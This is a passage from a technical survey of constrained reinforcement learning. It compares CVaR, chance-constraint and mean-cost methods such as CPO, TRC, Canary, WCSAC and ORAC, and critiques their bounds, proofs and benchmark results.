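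With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and m = 0.1, the mean cost can exceed the limit by at most 1.3. With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is useless at γ = 0.99. The paper's claim that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training is therefore too strong. The guarantee described in its abstract is only for "near-constraint satisfaction".

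In practice, CPO kept close to its limits. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples and avoid bombs. They compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region steps. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually, but its cost overshot or undershot the limit before then. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed near the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting with λ = 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

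Most of these runs added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the constrained cost, which gave CPO a safety margin against its approximation errors. All the constraints were on average cost, so the experiments don't show what happened in the tail.

### Why CVaR does not fit directly

CPO needs an advantage for each action, which requires the constrained quantity to be an expected sum of per-step costs. CVaR isn't such a sum, because it averages the total cost over only the worst episodes.

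For a fixed ν, the augmented state described earlier can avoid this problem by letting CPO's update and bound apply to the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, which is an upper bound on the CVaR. But ν has to change with the policy.

Zhang, Leng and colleagues combined a trust region with a CVaR constraint in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their method, CVaR-CPO, uses a distributional cost critic, which learns the whole distribution of future cost. With such a critic, one can estimate a quantile and the average cost beyond it without relying only on the few worst episodes in a batch.

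Tangri and Calliess implemented CVaR-CPO with the same trust region and line search as CPO, changing only how they computed the constraint's value and gradient. They object that the distributional critic adds complexity and that the constraint gradient still depends on a small share of the episodes.

### TRC and the Gaussian shortcut

Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, avoid estimating the tail. They assume that the episode cost has a Gaussian distribution, for which CVaR equals the mean plus a fixed number k of standard deviations. Their experiments use α = 0.875, which gives k ≈ 1.65. The constraint becomes

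E[Z] + k · √( E[Z²] − E[Z]² ) ≤ β.

The mean is already a sum of per-step costs. To make E[Z²] one as well, let the current step cost c and the rest of the episode cost Z′. Then

(c + γZ′)² = c² + 2γcZ′ + γ²Z′².

On average, we can replace Z′ in the middle term with V_C(s′), the expected future cost from the next state. Each step contributes c² + 2γc·V_C(s′), and later contributions are discounted by γ² per step instead of γ. TRC trains one critic for the future cost and another for its square. It uses their advantages to approximate the whole constraint, linearises this approximation, and solves the same kind of problem as CPO. If no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, TRC takes a recovery step that reduces the estimated CVaR.

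Kim and Oh also derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, which includes an error term proportional to the largest change in action probabilities in any state. TRC omits this term from its update because it would make the steps very small. The bound also applies only to the Gaussian formula, which can be well below the true CVaR. If an episode has a cost of 80 with probability 0.125 and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at α = 0.875 is 80, but the formula gives about 54.

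The proof also contains an error. It bounds the change in E[Z²] using the largest expected future cost over all states, but it should use the largest over all state-action pairs. If the old policy almost never takes a costly action, the first maximum can be near zero while the second is large, so the paper's bound can be too low. The error doesn't affect training, because the algorithm drops the error term.

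Kim and Oh tested TRC on three simulated robots that had to reach goals without entering hazard areas. They also trained a policy in simulation for a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, and ran it on the real robot without further training. The simulation scores divide total reward by one plus the number of violations:

| Method | Point robot | Car robot | Four-legged robot | Reward, real Jackal | Collisions, real Jackal |
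|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 8.3 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 5.6 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 0 of 10 |

On the point and car robots, the 2017 policy gradient and CPPO scored zero or less. Kim and Oh attribute this to noisy CVaR estimates, but neither method uses a trust region, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the missing trust region. Kim and Oh gave CPO a fairer chance by trying three mean-cost limits and reporting the best result.

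TRC outperformed the second-best method by an average factor of 1.93. Most of that advantage comes from the Jackal, where the factor was 3.91, while the three simulated robots averaged 1.27. Ten runs on the real robot are also too few to draw strong conclusions about rare collisions.

Kim and Oh report that TRC met its CVaR limit in every task. However, they calculated the final CVaR from the mean and variance of the violations, using the same Gaussian formula as TRC, so the result doesn't test the Gaussian assumption. That assumption is especially doubtful in the Jackal task, where a collision ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps remaining. Most episodes would therefore have a low cost and a few a very high one.

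### Off-policy data and several constraints

TRC discards its data after each update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) describes TRC's successor, OffTRC, which also learns from episodes that earlier policies produced. OffTRC keeps the Gaussian formula.

*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extends this approach in an algorithm called SDAC. Its critic predicts quantiles of the future cost. SDAC averages these quantiles and their squares to compute the mean and standard deviation used in TRC's constraint, so it doesn't use the tail of the learned distribution directly. Kim, Lee and Oh say that an exact CVaR constraint would be possible with the extra variable ν, but that learning ν can destabilise training.

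They acknowledge that the mean-plus-deviation formula may reduce uncertainty instead of risk. For example, suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. B is never worse than A, and both have a CVaR of 10. But B has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so with k = 1.65 the formula gives 13.95 for B and only 10 for A. With a limit of 12, A would satisfy the constraint and B would violate it.

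SDAC also has a new recovery step for tasks with several constraints, where reducing one violation at a time can make another worse. Using linear approximations of the constraints, SDAC computes the smallest step that reduces every violation and keeps the other constraints satisfied. If that step would leave the trust region, SDAC shortens it. Kim, Lee and Oh prove that repeated recovery steps satisfy all the constraints in finite time if the trust region is small enough. The proof assumes that the constraints are convex in the policy parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

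SDAC met the constraint in all four simulated navigation tasks, which used α = 0.75. It averaged 1.78 times fewer violations during training than the second-best method, and its rewards were in the middle or upper part of the range. On two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, it satisfied three constraints in 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best method. These tests constrained only average costs, so they are evidence that the recovery step works, but not that SDAC limits tail costs.

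### Canary and Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, also uses the mean and variance but doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. It enforces the chance constraint P(Z > ℓ) ≤ ε, where ℓ is the cost limit β and ε is the permitted probability 1 − α of exceeding it.

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that the cost exceeds its mean by t or more, for any t > 0:

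P(Z − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

We can derive the inequality by adding a positive number u to both sides of Z − μ ≥ t. Whenever this event occurs, (Z − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². The average of (Z − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the event's probability is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². This bound is smallest at u = σ²/t, which gives the inequality.

Now set t = ℓ − μ and require the right-hand side to be at most ε:

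σ² ≤ ε σ² + ε(ℓ − μ)².

Moving εσ² to the left and dividing by ε gives Canary's constraint:

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ.

The condition on the mean is needed because squaring removes the sign of ℓ − μ. With ℓ = 100, means of 30 and 170 give the same right-hand side.

For ε = 0.02, √(1/ε − 1) = 7, so the constraint requires the mean plus seven standard deviations to be at most ℓ. If ℓ = 100, the standard deviation may be at most 10 when the mean is 30 and at most 5 when the mean is 65. The Gaussian CVaR formula would replace the seven with about 2.4 at the same tail share.

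No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter than Canary's. For example, a policy whose episodes cost 100 with probability 0.02 and about 28.6 otherwise has a mean cost of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so no valid bound based on those two values can put the probability of reaching 100 below 2%. The policy's CVaR at α = 0.98 is also 100. Any policy that meets Canary's constraint also meets the CVaR constraint with the same limit. But for a Gaussian cost with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of exceeding 100 is about one in a trillion. Canary can therefore reject policies that are far safer than the user asked for.

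### Canary's augmented cost and update

Canary also writes the squared episode cost as a sum over steps, but it looks back where TRC looks ahead. If yₜ is the discounted cost accumulated before step t, the augmented cost of the step is

c̃ₜ = γᵗcₜ² + 2yₜcₜ,

and the discounted sum of these costs is Z². Suppose two steps cost 3 and 4, without discounting. The total is 7, and its square is 49. Canary assigns 9 to the first step and 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40 to the second. TRC assigns 9 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 33 to the first and 16 to the second. TRC needs a prediction of future cost for this, whereas Canary needs only the past, but has to add yₜ and γᵗ to the state.

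Expanding the variance turns the constraint into B ≤ 0, where

B = (1/ε − 1)E[Z²] + 2ℓμ − μ²/ε − ℓ².

CPO's approximation applies to E[Z²] and μ. But μ² is the square of an average and can't be written as a sum over steps, so Canary approximates μ and squares the result.

Each update then has three possible forms:

1. If no policy in the trust region brings the estimated mean down to ℓ, Canary reduces the mean as much as possible.
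2. If the mean can meet its limit but B can't, Canary reduces B as much as possible while keeping the mean at or below ℓ.
3. If both conditions can hold, Canary maximises the return subject to both.

When the mean cost μ is above ℓ, the algorithm has to reduce μ before it reduces B, because raising μ further increases (ℓ − μ)² and so lowers B. An update that only reduced B could therefore raise the mean cost.

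For updates of the third kind, Tangri and Calliess prove that

B ≤ K [ (1/ε − 1)a₂ + 2|ℓ|a₁ + (2a₁/ε)( |μ_old| + a₁/(1 − γ) ) ]

and μ ≤ ℓ + K a₁, where K = √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor for costs, μ_old is the mean cost before the update, and a₁ and a₂ correspond to m in CPO's bound, with a₁ for the ordinary cost and a₂ for the augmented cost. The limit on the mean is the same as CPO's.

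B is measured in squared cost, so its size is hard to interpret. With ε = 0.02, ℓ = 100 and a mean of 30, a B of 4,900 would mean a variance of 200, and Cantelli's inequality would then bound the violation probability at 3.9% instead of 2%. But with δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99, a₁ = 0.1 and an old mean of 30, the terms containing a₁ can by themselves bring B to 588,000.

### Discounting and estimation error

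The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes both bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A smaller trust region can offset this, but it also slows learning. Tangri and Calliess set γ to 1 for costs in their experiments, which makes K infinite, so their theorem gives no guarantee for any of the reported runs.

Canary also often failed to satisfy its own constraint. In two of the three tasks, B averaged above zero over the second half of training in all 30 runs. The mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in one task and 5.0 in the other, short of the required seven. Most of these runs still kept the violation probability below 2%, because Cantelli's inequality allows for much worse cost distributions than the ones that occurred.

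The bounds of CPO and Canary also assume exact advantages and average costs, but the algorithms estimate both from a batch. Tangri and Calliess argue that estimates of the mean and variance are less noisy than tail estimates when ε is small and most episodes have some cost. Estimates of the mean and variance can still miss a rare disaster. For the policy whose episodes cost 100 with probability 0.02 and about 28.6 otherwise, a batch of 50 episodes has a 36% chance of containing none of the expensive ones. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the policy would appear far inside the limit when it is exactly on the boundary.

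## Off-policy actor-critic methods that learn the cost distribution

CPO, TRC and Canary collect new episodes for every update. Off-policy algorithms also learn from steps that earlier policies took, so they need fewer episodes, which matters if each episode can do damage. But old episodes don't show the costs the current policy would incur, so an off-policy algorithm can't find the current policy's CVaR by sorting them by cost. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains a critic to predict the distribution of future cost and calculates the CVaR from that distribution.

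### Replayed data and soft actor-critic

An off-policy algorithm stores every step in a replay buffer, as a record of the state s, the action a, the reward, the cost c and the next state s′. Each update uses a random batch of these records. Let Q_C(s, a) be a critic's prediction of the mean discounted future cost. Its training target for a stored step is

c + γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where the current policy chooses a′. The critic therefore learns about the current policy even if a much older one chose a.

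Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a popular off-policy actor-critic algorithm. It encourages exploration by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, where entropy measures how random the policy's actions are. It also trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because training tends to push the policy toward actions whose value a critic overestimates.

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic Q_C and a multiplier λ to enforce a mean-cost constraint. The policy favours actions with a high value of Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a), where Q_R is the reward critic. The multiplier rises when the batch average of Q_C exceeds the limit. WCSAC changes only the cost term, so SAC-Lagrangian is its natural baseline.

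### From mean and variance to CVaR

WCSAC has a second cost critic, V_C(s, a), for the variance of the future cost. Its target comes from the same expansion of (c + γZ′)² that TRC uses:

(c + γ Q_C(s′, a′))² + γ² V_C(s′, a′) − Q_C(s, a)².

WCSAC then makes the same Gaussian assumption as TRC. To find the multiple k of the standard deviation, let φ be the density of a standard normal variable and q its α-quantile. The integral of xφ(x) from q upwards is φ(q), so the average of the variable beyond q is φ(q)/(1 − α). The CVaR estimate is therefore

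Γ(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) + k √V_C(s, a), with k = φ(q)/(1 − α).

The factor k is 0.20 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.9. Γ replaces Q_C in the updates of the policy and λ.

The critics predict discounted costs, so WCSAC also converts the episode limit β into a discounted limit of β(1 − γᵀ)/((1 − γ)T), where T is the number of steps in an episode. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a limit of 15 becomes 1.5. The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode.

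The variance critic is biased because its loss compares standard deviations instead of variances. For example, if two equally likely next states give variance targets of 4 and 196, the variance should be 100, which is a standard deviation of 10. But the loss is smallest at a standard deviation of 8, the average of 2 and 14.

### The first comparison with mean-cost SAC

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in Safety Gym, an earlier version of Safety Gymnasium. A simulated robot starts at a random position and drives to a fixed goal past a fixed hazard area. Each step in the hazard costs 1, and the limit is 15 per episode. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds and ran 300 test episodes:

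| Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its mean-cost limit, but almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. Their average cost was 141.8, more than twice that of the worst tenth without a constraint. WCSAC with α = 0.9 reduced this average to 14.3, just inside the limit, but had the lowest return in the table.

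The tail constraint may not explain all of WCSAC's improvement over SAC-Lagrangian. At α = 0.1, WCSAC's constraint is almost the same as a mean-cost constraint, but that version still reduced the worst-10% cost from 141.8 to 31.4 and had twice the return of SAC-Lagrangian. With only three seeds, one bad training run could account for much of the difference.

### The quantile critic

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the two cost critics with an implicit quantile network. The network takes a state, an action and a number u between 0 and 1, and predicts the u-quantile of the future cost. At u = 0.9, its loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as much as predicting too high, so the best prediction is one that the cost exceeds 10% of the time. WCSAC estimates the CVaR by averaging predictions for random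 values of u between α and 1.

The CVaR estimate gets less reliable as the tail shrinks. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the CVaR estimate is off by at most δ/√(1 − α). This bound is about 1.4δ at α = 0.5 and 10δ at α = 0.99.

The new tests used ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per algorithm. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, and in CarButton, a car-like robot must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. The cost limit is 25 in both. The Gaussian version without a tail constraint is SAC-Lagrangian.

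| Critic | Constraint | PointGoal return | Mean cost | Worst 50% | CarButton return | Mean cost | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean | 23.08 | 40.39 | 61.19 | 11.45 | 65.03 | 80.86 |
| Gaussian | CVaR, α = 0.5 | 19.50 | 37.23 | 38.29 | 7.06 | 58.51 | 62.97 |
| Quantile | Mean | 15.46 | 23.41 | 28.74 | 1.40 | 24.02 | 32.34 |
| Quantile | CVaR, α = 0.5 | 9.23 | 20.80 | 22.60 | 0.64 | 15.95 | 20.13 |

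Each algorithm stayed within its limit only when it used the quantile critic. Changing the critic also reduced costs more than changing the constraint did. With the quantile critic, switching from a mean to a CVaR constraint cut the worst-50% cost in PointGoal by 21% and the return by 40%. In CarButton, the CVaR-constrained robot stayed safe by achieving almost nothing, with a return only 3% of unconstrained SAC's.

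Some of these tails look too thin. In PointGoal, the Gaussian critic with a CVaR constraint had a mean cost of 37.23 and a worst-half average of 38.29, so the best half averaged 36.17. Costs should vary far more when every episode has a new layout. The evaluation may have averaged groups of episodes before selecting the worst half, which would hide part of the tail.

WCSAC also departs from the 2017 theory, which requires λ to be updated more slowly than the other variables. Yang and colleagues usually give λ a higher learning rate than the networks, because otherwise the policy doesn't become safe fast enough. They don't prove convergence.

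### How wrong a Gaussian tail can be

Tangri and Calliess checked the Gaussian assumption on the policies that Canary learned. In their EcoAnt task, the cost limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost, so under a Gaussian distribution, the probability of exceeding it would be about one in a billion. The actual rate was about 0.2%, two million times higher. In their PointGoal task, the Gaussian estimate was too low by a factor of 30,000.

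These factors apply to the probability of a very distant threshold. The error in WCSAC's CVaR is much smaller, because the mean and standard deviation limit how large the CVaR can be. For any distribution, it is at most the mean plus √(α/(1 − α)) standard deviations, the same multiple that Canary uses:

| α | Gaussian k | Largest possible k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
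| 0.98 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

The error can still be large for a small tail, as in the TRC example, where the formula gave 54 instead of 80. At α = 0.5, however, the formula underestimates by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

The Gaussian shape therefore can't explain much of the failure in PointGoal, where α was 0.5. SAC-Lagrangian, which doesn't use the variance, also exceeded its mean-cost limit by 15. The likelier cause is that the critic underestimated the mean cost. Yang and colleagues found that λ quickly settled at a low value in these runs, as if the policy were already safe.

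The Gaussian shape failed in a toy problem. A spy goes on a series of missions and leaves traces, which are the cost, but has to retire after five missions if the early results are poor. The distribution of total cost therefore has two separate peaks. The Gaussian version met its CVaR limit when the tail covered at least 70% of episodes, but exceeded it by more as the tail shrank. The quantile version met the limit at every tail size, though it became too cautious for small tails.

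### The tail from one state and the tail of an episode

A more accurate distribution still leaves a mismatch between the constraint and Γ(s, a). The constraint applies to the CVaR of the whole episode's cost, but Γ(s, a) is the CVaR of the discounted future cost after taking action a in state s. To update λ, WCSAC averages Γ over stored states from all stages of many episodes. Yang and colleagues argue that this is valid if episodes are long or discounting is strong, because every state then works like a starting state.

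It can still give the wrong answer in long episodes. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, γ = 0.99, α = 0.9 and β = 20, so the discounted limit is 2. Under policy A, each step has an independent 1% chance of a cost of 1. Under policy B, 90% of episodes have no cost. In the other 10%, the robot is in a cramped room, which it can see, and each step has a 10% chance of a cost of 1. Both policies have a mean episode cost of 10.

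| | Policy A | Policy B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the episode cost | 16 | 100 | 20 |
| Average Γ over stored states | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

For A, the discounted future cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, so Γ is 1 + 1.75 × 0.7, or about 2.2. For B, Γ is about 13.7 in the cramped room and 0 elsewhere, which averages 1.4. WCSAC would therefore raise λ for A, even though A meets the limit, and lower it for B, whose CVaR is five times the limit. An exact quantile critic would give about 2.5 for A and 1.4 for B, so λ would still move in the wrong direction in both cases.

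The averaging goes wrong because the danger in policy B lasts for a whole episode. A tenth of the stored states come from cramped rooms, and the safe states outweigh them in the average. Safety Gym's random layouts also last for a whole episode, so a similar error is possible there.

Γ also leaves out the cost already incurred, so WCSAC has the same limitation as the policy without a budget in the earlier gambling task.

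In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), Jiang, Mai and colleagues argue more broadly that methods that turn a limit on whole episodes into limits on single decisions can be too lax or too strict, because they rely on estimated costs. Their version of SAC adds the exact cost so far to the state and reduces the reward once the total passes β. In one variant, the penalty is proportional to the excess over β, which amounts to a limit on E[(Z − β)⁺]. They describe this as a CVaR constraint, but it is weaker than the one defined here. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with ν = β, an average excess of b guarantees only that the CVaR is at most β + b/(1 − α).

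### Setting λ from observed episodes

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* presents a simpler correction in an algorithm called SL-SAC. It keeps a list of recent episode costs and updates λ from their CVaR:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (CVaR of recent episode costs − β)).

These are undiscounted costs of whole episodes, so the update can use β without converting it. It would correctly lower λ for policy A and raise it for policy B. It also protects against a critic that underestimates costs, the paper's main objection to WCSAC. The estimate lags a little behind the policy because the list includes episodes from slightly older versions of it.

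λ now responds to the right quantity, but the policy update still uses the critic's Γ(s, a), so the penalty that λ multiplies does not account for past cost. A large enough λ may bring the episode CVaR within the limit while reducing reward more than necessary.

SL-SAC also adds random noise when training its reward critics, to stop them from settling on poor solutions. It does not add noise when training the cost critic, because the noise made the quantile estimates unstable.

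The main test covered ten Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and α = 0.5. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven tasks, tying with WCSAC in one of them. It had the highest return of any method within the limit in four of the six velocity tasks, but in none of the four navigation tasks. The results give cost only as a mean per episode, so they don't show whether SL-SAC met its CVaR constraint.

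The mean can also hide bad training runs. In the hopping-robot task, SL-SAC's cost is 12.53 ± 23.38. The paper describes its ± values as standard errors across seeds, but with five seeds and no negative costs, a standard error can't exceed the mean. If 23.38 is the standard deviation across seeds, at least one of the five policies had a mean cost above 45.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan et al., 2026) also uses the costs of whole episodes, but it doesn't learn a cost distribution. It compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the user considers safe. If the two differ too much, it stops optimizing reward and only reduces cost. It counts every cost above the limit as equal to the limit, so it responds to how often violations happen but not to how severe they are. This makes it closer to a chance constraint than to CVaR.

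### Why tail penalties can stall exploration

McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC can be too cautious to discover a safe solution. In their maze, a short path to the goal usually costs 2 but costs 20 if a guard is present. A long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5 and α is 0.95. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7 and a CVaR of 20, so it satisfies a constraint on mean cost but violates one on CVaR. The long path satisfies both, but WCSAC sometimes took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think that it overestimated the cost of the long path and so didn't explore it enough to correct the estimate.

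Their algorithm, ORAC, collects data with a separate, more optimistic policy, which is possible because off-policy training accepts data from any policy. ORAC trains several quantile critics for cost and measures how much they disagree. At each step, it makes three calculations:

1. It lowers each predicted cost quantile in proportion to the disagreement and averages the tail quantiles, which gives an optimistic CVaR. It raises the predicted reward in the same way.
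2. It reduces λ by the amount by which the optimistic CVaR is below the limit, or increases λ if the CVaR is above the limit.
3. It shifts the policy's average action towards a higher optimistic reward minus the adjusted λ times the optimistic CVaR.

For example, with λ = 1, a limit of 2 and an optimistic CVaR of 1.2, the adjusted λ is 0.2, so cost barely restrains exploration. The shift shrinks to zero by the end of training. The second calculation depends on the units of cost, because it subtracts a cost from λ, which measures reward per unit of cost. Counting each violation as 10 instead of 1 would change how the agent explores.

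With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC found the long path in all ten training runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. Across both settings, ORAC found it in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

McCarthy and colleagues also trained agents to control a building's temperature through random power cuts, with a cost limit of 720 and α = 0.95. ORAC and WCSAC both met the limit, with CVaRs of about 703 and 700. ORAC had the higher reward of the two, at −1,299 compared with −1,418. SAC-Lagrangian's reward was much higher, at −606, but its mean cost was 773, so it exceeded the limit even on average.

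The navigation tests used two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with episodes shortened to 400 steps and a limit of 10. McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten seeds and ran each policy for 100 episodes:

| Algorithm | PointGoal reward | Mean cost | Worst 50% | Worst 25% | PointButton reward | Mean cost | Worst 50% | Worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
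| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.75 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.75 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are small compared with the variation between runs. Both came close to their CVaR limits, and in PointGoal they earned more than 90% of SAC-Lagrangian's reward. WCSAC here is an improved version that estimates CVaR with the variable ν, following Kim, Cho and colleagues. In a separate test with five seeds, α = 0.5 and a CVaR limit of 10, the original quantile version had CVaRs of 14.3 in PointGoal and 25.8 in PointButton, while the improved version had 9.0 and 13.0.

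The tail-constrained policies also have much lower mean costs, and their tails are no smaller relative to the mean. In PointGoal, the worst 25% of episodes cost 2.0 times the mean under SAC-Lagrangian and about 2.6 times the mean under ORAC with α = 0.75. A stricter limit on mean cost might have reduced the tail just as much. McCarthy and colleagues didn't test one, and their SAC-Lagrangian agents didn't meet the existing mean-cost limit of 10.

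## Tail and mean constraints trained on the same tasks

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the tasks, cost limits and confidence levels differ. A few teams have trained policies with several kinds of constraint under one protocol. Tangri and Calliess ran a large comparison, but only of tail constraints. Other papers include an ordinary mean-cost constraint, but most measure the tail poorly or not at all.

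### Five algorithms under a 2% limit

Tangri and Calliess allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit, so α = 0.98. They wrote their own versions of three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and each step has a cost of half the squared size of its motor commands. PointGoal is a version of the navigation task described earlier. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid, and each visit to an icy tile has a cost of 1. The cost limits are 150 for EcoAnt, 100 for PointGoal and 5.5 for IcyLake.

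The Canary paper compares its trust-region method, which is based on the mean and variance of the cost, with four other algorithms. CPPO and CVaR-CPO limit the CVaR. CPO normally limits the mean cost, but here each episode's cost is replaced by 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, which turns the mean constraint into a chance constraint. PPO has no constraint.

Each algorithm was trained with 30 seeds per task. The violation rate is the share of episodes in the second half of training that exceed the limit, and a seed counts as safe if its rate is at most 2%.

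| Algorithm | EcoAnt violations | Safe seeds | Reward | PointGoal violations | Safe seeds | Reward | IcyLake violations | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| CPO with indicator | 3.0% | 0% | 203 | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
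| Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

Canary had the most safe seeds on EcoAnt and IcyLake, but its reward was 34% lower than CVaR-CPO's on EcoAnt and 28% lower on IcyLake. On PointGoal, the two had the same share of safe seeds, and their rewards differed by only about one standard error.

A policy that meets the CVaR limit also keeps its violation rate at or below 2%. The unsafe runs of CPPO and CVaR-CPO therefore exceeded the CVaR limit at some point in the second half of training. They were unsafe because the algorithms didn't enforce the limit, not because a CVaR limit is too weak.

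### Safety margins and steadiness

The share of safe seeds depends heavily on how far below 2% an algorithm's violation rate settles. CPO's target is exactly 2%, so even if it met this target on average, ordinary variation would leave about half its seeds above 2%. CVaR-CPO had a similar result on IcyLake, where the average violation rate was 2.0% and 53% of seeds were safe.

Tangri and Calliess also measured how much each seed's violation rate fluctuated late in training, after subtracting the noise from counting a finite number of episodes. On EcoAnt, the rate varied by 0.14 percentage points under Canary and 1.68 under CVaR-CPO. On IcyLake, the figures were 0.71 and 0.75, so steadier training can't explain Canary's advantage there. Most of its seeds settled further below the limit, but a few failed badly. The standard error of Canary's violation rate on IcyLake is 0.7 points, which is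 only possible if at least one of the four unsafe seeds had a rate of roughly 10% or more.

Canary's margin can be much larger than the user wants. On EcoAnt, its violation rate was a tenth of the permitted rate. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds ended up strictly inside Canary's own constraint, so their policies earned less reward than even this conservative constraint would have allowed. In another IcyLake test, with a cost limit of 15 and 500 seeds, violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of the permitted rates. A user who wanted a 2% violation rate could perhaps set the permitted rate to 4% and still get 2%, but Cantelli's inequality would then guarantee only 4%.

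One could also make CVaR-CPO safer by lowering its cost limit. Tangri and Calliess didn't compare the algorithms at equal violation rates, so the table mostly doesn't show which one gets the most reward for a given level of safety. EcoAnt is a partial exception, because CPPO had more violations and less reward there than the other three constrained algorithms, and CPO had fewer violations and more reward than CVaR-CPO.

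### Why small tails are hard to estimate

Tangri and Calliess attribute part of Canary's advantage to less noisy estimates. They measure noise by the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Only tail episodes contribute to the gradient of CVaR, and a batch of N episodes contains (1 − α)N of them on average. If the VaR is positive and no single cost there has positive probability, the relative variance of the gradient estimate is at least

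α / ((1 − α)N).

With 100 episodes, this gives 0.09 at α = 0.9 and 0.49 at α = 0.98. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is at least 30% and 70% of the gradient's length, respectively. The actual batches were small; on EcoAnt, each update used 20 simulated robots for 100 steps each. Even if every robot had completed one episode, a 2% tail would have contained an episode only once in two or three updates. The indicator has a similar problem, because only episodes over the limit contribute to its gradient, and these become rarer as the policy gets safer.

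Canary estimates the mean and the squared cost from every episode that has any cost. If a fraction f of N episodes has a cost, the relative variance of these estimates is proportional to 1/(fN), which doesn't grow as the tail shrinks. This is consistent with measurements on IcyLake, where lowering the permitted violation rate raised the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR estimates but not of Canary's.

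The advantage disappears if costs are rare, as with a robot that almost never collides. When fewer than 1 − α of the episodes have any cost, the VaR is zero and CVaR uses the same episodes as Canary.

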